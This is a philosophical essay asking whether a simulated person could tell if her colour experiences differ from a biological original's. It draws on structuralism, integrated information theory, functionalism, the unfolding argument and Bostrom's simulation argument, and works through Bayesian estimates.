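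The test may not even show that an agent has any experience. Yampolskiy cites artificial neural networks that show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and concludes that even simple AI systems are rudimentarily conscious. But a review he quotes describes older models that showed similar biases without any learning, because they either imitated the way cells filter an image or analysed statistics of the environment. If filtering an image is enough to produce the wrong answer about the lines, a sceptic can explain the answer without supposing that the model sees anything.

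### Whether there is anything beyond the structure

Structuralists about qualia could reply that these tests miss nothing, because the quality of an experience consists entirely of its relations to other experiences. On this view, an experience is one of red solely because of how similar it is to experiences of orange, green and every other color. Chalmers says something similar about physical objects, but he makes an exception for consciousness. Holger Lyre of the University of Magdeburg, quoted in Infobae, says that each experience depends on all the others.

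If structuralism is true, the man with x, y and z has the same three experiences as the woman with a, b and c, and we were wrong to give his experiences different letters. Alien qualia with the same structure as human ones would then be impossible. So if Mara-S has experiences and correctly judges how alike they are, tomatoes would look to her as they look to Mara, and she could work this out without any information from outside her world.

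Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, defended a conclusion of this kind against Palmer. He argued that two different sets of experiences with the same internal relationships are not even logically possible, because nobody can coherently specify them. They are certainly hard to specify. Comparing an alien colour x with colours we know gives it a place among them, so it is no longer alien, but without such a comparison we can say only that it differs from the familiar colour a. However, a person blind from birth is in much the same position with every colour, and we don't conclude that colours are impossible.

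Another reply to Palmer, *The possibility of subisomorphic experiential differences* (1999), defends functionalism by appealing to the brain's complexity. It objects that a system isomorphic to human colour experience would be far more complex than the "colour machine" in Palmer's example. It also argues that the brain actively produces experience by processes scientists can investigate, so it contains no passive observer to witness differences that don't affect the structure. This works against anyone who imagines the mind as a spectator in front of an inner screen, but defenders of substrate dependence need no spectator. They can say that cells and chips produce different experiences while doing the same job.

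The main objection to structuralism is that relations need something to relate. Suppose one creature has only ever heard three tones, another has only ever seen three colours, and the distances among the tones are the same as those among the colours. If the quality of an experience consists entirely in its relations to other experiences, the two creatures have identical experiences. Yet one seems to hear and the other to see.

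A structuralist can say that the example is too small. We picture the tones as we hear them ourselves, connected to the rest of our hearing, and then pretend to leave those connections out. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) holds that the nature of colour experience depends on relations outside colour space as well as within it. Kawakita and colleagues similarly say that the more relations an experience has, the more uniquely it is characterised. A musical tone may resemble a certain colour, but it resembles other sounds more. A whole human mind contains so many relations that perhaps only our experiences could have them.

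Extra relations make swaps harder. If red is warm and exciting as well as close to orange, fewer things can take its place while everything else stays the same. But alien qualia replace all of a person's experiences together, and such a replacement can preserve any number of relations, just as x, y and z preserved three. To rule it out, structuralists need a reason to think that there is nothing to replace, and adding more relations doesn't give them one.

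Symmetrical spaces are a problem for structuralism too. In the even space, a and c have the same relations, since each is at distance 1 from b and distance 2 from the other. If an experience's quality consists only in its relations to other experiences, nothing about a makes it a rather than c, although they are the least alike experiences in that space. The structuralist can say that a and c are two experiences only because they are so unlike each other, or can agree with Hilbert and Kalderon that no quality space is symmetrical. If Hilbert and Kalderon are wrong, and Shoemaker's person who sees only greys is possible, black and white would have the same relations in that person's experience, and it is hard to believe that nothing else would differ in how they look.

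Even if structuralism is true, Mara-S can apply it to herself only if she knows that she has experiences. One commenter in the forum discussion *is red for gpt 4 the same as red for you* thought that a structural account made inverted qualia extremely unlikely, but that an artificial network could acquire a similar structure without feeling anything. The commenter said that whether a system experiences anything is a completely separate question.

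Faded qualia also remain possible under structuralism. If silicon has made two shades of red look the same to Mara-S, the structure of her experience is no longer Mara's, and a structuralist should agree that some of her qualia have changed. Yet she still rates the two shades as different. The structuralist could remove this mismatch between her ratings and her experience by adopting Shoemaker's account of likeness, which would make her ratings right by definition. But a patient who called a dull grey and a bright red very different would then be right too, even if, as most people would put it, he could hardly see any colour.

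## What evidence from outside could tell an inhabitant

To find out whether her experience differs from Mara's, Mara-S would need a true theory of which physical systems have which experiences. She would also need to know about the hardware that runs her world, because she would have to apply the theory to it. She cannot find out from colour ratings or an examination of her retinas.

An inhabitant's science can't directly tell her which theory of consciousness is right or what kind of computer runs her world. Neuroscientists there put simulated electrodes into simulated brains and compare the recordings with what simulated patients say. These experiments show how one record in the computer's memory affects another, and they would give the same results on a computer built of silicon, glass or water pipes. Scientists in a matching biological world also get the same results, so both groups will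 tend to favour the same theories. Even if the simulated scientists favour the right theory, they will apply it to simulated neurons, which may be the wrong things to apply it to.

### What integrated information theory predicts

Several theories imply that Mara-S would have different experiences from Mara, or none. The most precise is Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts IIT with functionalism and biological views because it makes consciousness depend on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological.

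IIT assumes that every experience has certain features, such as being unified and definite. According to the theory, a physical system can have these features only if its parts affect one another in certain ways. Roughly, researchers imagine cutting the system into pieces and calculate how much the cut would change what its present state implies about its past and future. If some cut would change nothing, the system scores zero and, according to IIT, has no experience as a whole. If a system has experience, the theory holds that the pattern of causes and effects among its parts determines what the experience is like.

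Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of small systems built from on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic computer programmed to simulate the other with full functional equivalence. They concluded that two such systems can differ in experience, regardless of what the simulated system does. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one pair, in which a computer with 117 logic gates simulates a system with four. The computer does everything the four gates do, but as a whole it scores zero. Some small groups of its gates have causal structures of their own, but these are unrelated to the four gates and would be the same whatever system the computer simulated.

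*Consciousness* (2014) predicts that a computer simulating a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses would divide into many tiny systems with low scores, because each element of a digital circuit connects to only a few others. None of these systems would be Mara-S. If one of them felt anything, the feeling would have little to do with whether she was looking at a tomato or at grass. IIT therefore implies that Mara-S, if run on an ordinary computer, has absent qualia rather than wrong ones.

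But IIT doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Engineers could presumably also build a machine as integrated as a brain but with a different causal structure. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) describe three circuits that share a function and overall dynamics but differ in causal structure. The closest case to the wrong-qualia scenario under IIT is a person running on hardware that differs from a brain in this way, who could behave exactly like Mara but have experiences unlike hers.

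Suppose IIT is true and Mara-S's colleagues discover it. They examine simulated neurons, find that these affect one another in dense loops, and calculate a high score. *Consciousness* treats that score as virtual, like the simulated brain. The colleagues would have the right theory but reach the wrong answer, because the score that matters is that of the computer running the simulation, which they have never seen.

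### Views on which the material matters

Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that chips could replace neurons, also doubts that anyone can say what a perfect copy of a brain would be. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he asks how closely the copy's timing would have to match the brain's. A process might take a millisecond longer in the copy, or two parallel processes might be slightly less synchronised. Such differences can matter because a neuron that fires a moment later may be acting with a different group of neurons.

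Godfrey-Smith bets that experience depends on the interaction between the firing of single neurons and slower electrical oscillations that spread across large parts of the brain. He takes this picture from Bruno van Swinderen, who studies flies. A computer can store an oscillation's state as a list of numbers and update them very quickly. According to Godfrey-Smith, this only represents the oscillation, whereas experience requires some physical version of it, with the right relations between its parts. He treats substrate independence as a matter of degree and thinks there is little of it, but he doesn't claim to have shown this, only that we lack positive reason to believe the opposite.

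The 2026 LessWrong post that ties a computer's experience to its hardware argues from simplicity. Its author wants a rule that takes a description of any physical system and gives that system's experience. A rule that goes straight from electromagnetic fields to experience might be short. A rule that goes through software has to turn fields into voltages, voltages into bits, and bits into program variables. The author argues that nothing in physics makes a particular set of voltages count as a number, and finds it absurd that the engineers' standard for storing decimals should be part of the laws of nature. The author would therefore give the longer rule less credence, using Solomonoff induction, a formal method that favours hypotheses a shorter program can express.

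Here the author confuses the length of a rule with the work of applying it. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, although calculating a comet's path can take pages. The rule "Systems with the same causal organisation have the same experience" is also short, and finding the organisation of a particular computer is part of applying it. But this defence works only if somebody can state briefly what counts as the causal organisation of any physical system. If that takes a long list of special cases, the list is part of the rule and the author's complaint is fair.

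The post also helps to explain why Mara-S couldn't report what her hardware feels. Engineers design digital circuits so that small physical disturbances, such as a slightly stronger field, don't turn a 0 into a 1. If experience belongs to the field, it could change without changing any bits, and so without changing what she says. In a brain, the author thinks, fields and neurons affect each other, so experience can influence speech.

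Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, formulates a stronger view, the biological requirement: under our laws of nature, nothing has an experience without having a biological state. He doesn't defend the requirement, but offers it as the claim that matters most to whether evidence about biology counts against conscious machines. If the requirement is true, Mara-S has no experience at all, rather than a different kind of experience.

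Saad also mentions theories that come closer to the wrong-qualia argument. On these theories, functional structure determines how a person's experiences relate to one another, and some further factor explains why she has those experiences instead of inverted ones with the same structure. Biology could be that factor. A defender of alien qualia can adapt the idea by saying that silicon also fills this role but gives rise to different experiences.

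Mara-S could write out the biological requirement word for word and find plenty of support for it, since every conscious creature she knows has cells. But if her word "biological" refers to simulated cells, she is stating a different requirement, which she meets. Saad notes that if we are in a simulation, consciousness might depend on silicon in the world that runs ours. Our biologists would then be in the same position as the biologists in her world.

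### The functionalist answer

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) accept that a machine can simulate a brain without having its organisation. Someone could label the states of a rock so that they appear to follow the steps of a mind. But if you disturbed the rock, its states would not change as the mind's would, because the observer supplied the labels. A system has an organisation of its own only if its states are real divisions within it that affect how it responds to disturbance.

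If consciousness depends on organisation in this sense, then any system that has the organisation has the experience, even if somebody also uses that system as a simulation. Kanai and Ma present this as a theorem but admit that it follows almost immediately from their definitions. On this view, to show that Mara-S lacks experience, a critic has to name a part of the brain's causal structure that matters to consciousness and that the computer lacks. Saying that simulated water isn't wet doesn't identify such a part.

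IIT does name one, so Kanai and Ma answer it separately. They object that IIT takes a computer's basic units to be pieces of hardware, when the units that matter might be combinations of those pieces. They also don't assume IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one scale, the one at which it is most unified. Without that rule, the computer could support Mara-S's experience at the scale of her simulated neurons, whatever happened at the scale of its gates. They don't claim to have refuted the rule, and they leave open which scale is right. This matters to the simplicity argument because we can't tell how short the functionalist's rule is until someone says how to choose the scale.

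Even if Mara-S is right about functionalism and understands her simulated brain perfectly, she could still not know whether the machine behind it meets the conditions for consciousness. The computer might have no working copy of her brain, only an enormous table listing what she will do after every possible history. Kanai and Ma hold that such a table could match all her behaviour without having the organisation that matters. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, similarly warns that ordinary computers "might implement the right organizations for consciousness but do so in the wrong way". He thinks the parts that play functional roles need a certain integrity, and that present computer designs aren't suitable for building unambiguously conscious systems.

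### Whether anyone could test these theories

The people who built the simulation can examine both its hardware and their own brains. That puts them in a better position than Mara-S, but they still have to decide which theory is true.

A small circuit that Kanai and Ma describe shows the problem. It has two memory cells, x and y, and an input, u, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the value that y had before. The new value of y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1, and otherwise it is 0. The circuit's output is x. If both cells start at 0 and the input is 1 only at the beginning, this happens:

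| Step | Input u | Output x | Cell y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The single input keeps going round the loop between the two cells. Engineers can build another circuit with no loop by using a separate pair of components for each step, with the pair for step 0 feeding the pair for step 1, and so on. This circuit's outputs are identical to the looped circuit's for any sequence of inputs up to the length the engineers planned for.

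*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that a system in which signals only travel forwards scores zero under IIT, because the whole generates no more information than its parts. Suppose one woman's brain has loops and another's is the unfolded version, in which signals only travel forwards. They answer every question alike, but under IIT only the woman with loops can be conscious. In their 2019 "unfolding argument", Doerig and colleagues concluded that theories of this kind are either false or outside science. Experimenters learn about other people's experience from what those people say and do, so they must either trust the unfolded woman's reports, which would mean IIT is wrong about her, or find a reason to trust anyone else's.

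Kleiner and Hoel generalized the argument in *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021). To test a theory, researchers compare the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience they infer from the system's reports. If the internal workings can vary while the reports stay the same, researchers can substitute a system for which the theory predicts a different experience, but they will still infer the same one. The theory must then be wrong about at least one of the two systems. But if its predictions can never differ from what researchers infer from the reports, no experiment could refute it. Mara and Mara-S give the same reports but have different internal workings, so a theory that assigns them different experiences must deny that both women's reports are accurate in the same sense.

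In reply, *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) defends functionalism by comparing a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, with a universal machine that simulates it. The two pass through different states and may take different numbers of steps, but they keep the same functional relationship between input and output. A theory that depends only on this relationship makes the same prediction for both machines, so substituting one for the other can't refute it. This removes an objection to such theories but gives no reason to believe them, because two cases they treat alike might still differ in experience.

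Kanai and Ma reply that researchers can interfere with a circuit's components as well as watch its inputs and outputs. To hold y at 0, they need to interfere with only one component in the circuit with a loop, but with a separate component for every step in the unfolded circuit. Experiments can therefore distinguish the two designs, but they can't show whether the difference matters to experience, which Kanai and Ma leave open.

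A defender of IIT could answer that researchers don't need to begin with such strange cases. They can test theories on ordinary people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and then apply the most successful theory to machines. Physicists similarly use laws tested on Earth to work out the temperature inside the sun. I think this is the best reply available to the simulation's builders, but it is weaker than the physicists' inference because tests on ordinary people never change a brain's physical causes while keeping its functional organisation fixed. IIT and a functionalist theory could therefore fit all the human results equally well and still imply different conclusions about the computer.

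Mara-S's colleagues can reason the same way, and they will begin by trusting one another's reports. If their experience of colour has faded, some of those reports are false, and they will base their theory on false reports without any sign that something is wrong.

### Flaws in the simulation

The wrong-qualia argument holds Mara-S's organisation fixed, but not the world around her, so she could see things that Mara never sees. A falling stone might hang in the air for a moment, or two distant valleys might contain identical pebbles in the same places. Enough discoveries like these could convince her that a computer runs her world.

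Mara-S would not notice other differences. Godfrey-Smith expects small changes in timing and movement when a brain's material changes. He says people outside could see them, but Mara-S has no biological brain to compare with her own. She also can't notice that the computer is slow, because her clock is equally slow.

Bayes's rule gives the value of a discovery. Let D be the claim that her qualia differ from those of biological people, and E some piece of evidence. Then

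$$P(D \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E \mid D)\,P(D) + P(E \mid \text{not-}D)\,P(\text{not-}D)}$$

Suppose she starts by giving D a probability of 0.3. She looks at a tomato and judges that it looks red and vivid. Her organisation fixes her judgement, so she is equally likely to make it whether or not D is true. If that likelihood is 0.99, Bayes' rule gives 0.297 / (0.297 + 0.693), which is 0.3 again. However often she repeats the observation, the probability stays at 0.3.

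A flaw in the simulation is different, because it is more likely if a computer runs her world. Suppose she has a 0.05 chance of finding a certain flaw if D is true and a 0.01 chance if it is false. If she finds it, the probability of D becomes 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.007), or about 0.68.

The flaw bears on only part of the question. D requires both that a computer runs her and that running on a computer changes experience. She might have reached 0.3 by giving the first a probability of one third and the second 0.9, in which case conclusive proof that she is simulated would raise the probability of D to 0.9. But she might instead have given the first 0.75 and the second 0.4, which also multiply to 0.3. The same proof would then raise it only to 0.4, and no flaw could take her to 0.68. A hanging stone is not evidence about how hardware produces experience, so it can't make her more confident of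 D than she already was that computers change experience.

### Testimony and transfer

The builders could tell her about the hardware, which she couldn't learn about through her own science. They might prove that they exist by rearranging the stars at her request, then send her a full description of the machine.

The builders may have no theory to support what they tell Mara-S about her experience. Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, suggest that even a very advanced civilisation might never understand how experience is related to basic physics. The builders can read every number in the computer's memory and listen to everything Mara-S says, but her reports match Mara's. If they tell her that her tomatoes look different from theirs, they are passing on a theory's prediction rather than an observation. She should believe it only as far as she believes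 they have solved the testing problem.

The inhabitant also has to trust the builders. Godfrey-Smith points out that anyone who suspects a simulation should suspect her memories too, and gives the example of the film *Dark City*, in which hidden experimenters keep rearranging people's memories. Builders who can move stars could also give her a false memory of having checked their story. If she found a flaw in the simulation, they could repair it and remove every record of it, including her memory.

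A report from a biological copy of Mara-S should not change how likely she thinks it is that simulated and biological experience differ. Suppose people outside the simulation grow a biological brain, put it into the state that corresponds to hers, and give it a body in their world. Someone who remembers being Mara-S wakes up there and looks at a tomato. If the copy is good, she says it looks just as tomatoes always have. But she would say this whether or not the look had changed, as the patient with Chalmers's switch would, and her new brain may use the new colours when it reconstructs her memory of the old look.

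If she says in surprise that the tomato looks green, the copy has not preserved her organisation. The builders may have crossed some connections between her eyes and her brain, which would have caused the same surprise in a silicon body. They could keep her old visual system running and connect it to the new brain, so she could look at both tomatoes at once. But whether she then calls the tomatoes alike depends on how they connect the two systems to the part of her brain that makes the comparison. Like Dennett's technicians with their reversible plug, they would have no independent way to find the right connection.

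If substrate dependence is true, the move gives her biological experience, and she is right when she thinks "tomatoes look like *this* to biological people". But she no longer has the silicon experience to compare it with.

### Counting simulated people

Most people will never see a hanging stone or hear from a builder. Bostrom argued that they should still take the possibility of being simulated seriously, because simulated people may vastly outnumber others. Summers and Arvan set out his formula for the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations:

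$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_p\, f_1\, \bar{N}_1}{f_p\, f_1\, \bar{N}_1 + 1}$$

Here f_p is the fraction of human civilisations that become technologically very advanced, f_1 is the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and N̄_1 is the average number of such simulations they run. Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes that advanced, one in ten of those wants to simulate its ancestors, and each of these runs a thousand simulations. The three numbers multiply to 10, so the fraction of people who are simulated is 10/11, or about 0.91. Bostrom held that someone with no other evidence should have this much confidence that she is simulated.

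Having experience might also be evidence that one isn't simulated. If simulated people have no experience, then anyone who does isn't simulated, however many simulations there are. Suppose Mara accepts that there are ten simulated people for each biological one, and thinks there is an even chance that simulated people feel nothing. If they feel nothing, she can't be one of them. If they do have experience, she is one of them with probability 10/11. Her overall probability of being simulated is the average of 0 and 10/11, which is 5/11, or about 0.45.

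She could also treat herself as a random choice from everyone who behaves like a person. She could then be any of eleven people if simulated people feel nothing, and any of eleven if they have experiences, which makes 22 equally likely possibilities. Her experience rules out the ten in which she is simulated and feels nothing. She is simulated in ten of the remaining twelve, so the probability that she is simulated is 10/12, or about 0.83. This method gives a higher figure because it also counts her experience as evidence that simulated people have experiences. Which method to use is part of a wider dispute about how to reason from one's own existence, but Bostrom's formula, which counts only people with experiences like ours, better fits the method that gives 0.45.

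Both methods require Mara to know that she has experience. A Mara-S without qualia would start from the same sentence, do the same arithmetic and lower her estimate by the same amount, although she should have raised it to certainty.

If simulated people have experiences that merely differ from ours, Mara cannot rule out being simulated just because she has experience. The only useful evidence would be how the tomato looks to her. She can think that it looks like *this*, but "this" could be either the look that biological people get or the look that computers produce. If she has no idea which, the look is equally likely in either case, and her probability of being simulated stays at 0.91. If a theory made her 80 per cent confident that this was the biological look, that probability would fall to 2 / (2 + 0.8), or about 0.71.

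It is hard to see how she could get such a theory. Anything she read about biological colours and their resemblances would fit alien colours equally well. She would have to know which quality the text described, and she could learn that by looking at a tomato only if she already knew she was biological.

Bostrom was counting people with experiences like ours, and "ours" refers to whatever experiences we have. If we are simulated, simulated people have experiences like ours and biological people should be left out of the count. So we can't refute his argument by assuming that simulated people have alien qualia and excluding them.

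Doubts about substrate independence might still lower estimates of how many simulated minds there are. Godfrey-Smith points out that simulated minds take few resources to make only if they are pure software, and asks why anyone would want to build so many. Summers and Arvan cite evidence that brains work partly by continuous physical changes, such as variations in the electric fields around neurons, which a digital computer only represents with numbers. They add that on panpsychism, the view that experience or something close to it is a basic feature of matter, digital people may have no experience or an incoherent one. They don't commit themselves to panpsychism, but argue that if it is true, the only way to live in a simulation may be as a biological brain connected to a computer, and few advanced people would choose a life as ordinary as ours.

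Mara and Mara-S could each use this argument to set aside the worry that she is Mara-S. The evidence about neurons comes from laboratories, and Mara-S's world has the same laboratories with the same results. Mara-S can therefore read that brains depend on continuous fields, notice that her own experience is rich and orderly, and conclude that no digital computer could be producing it.
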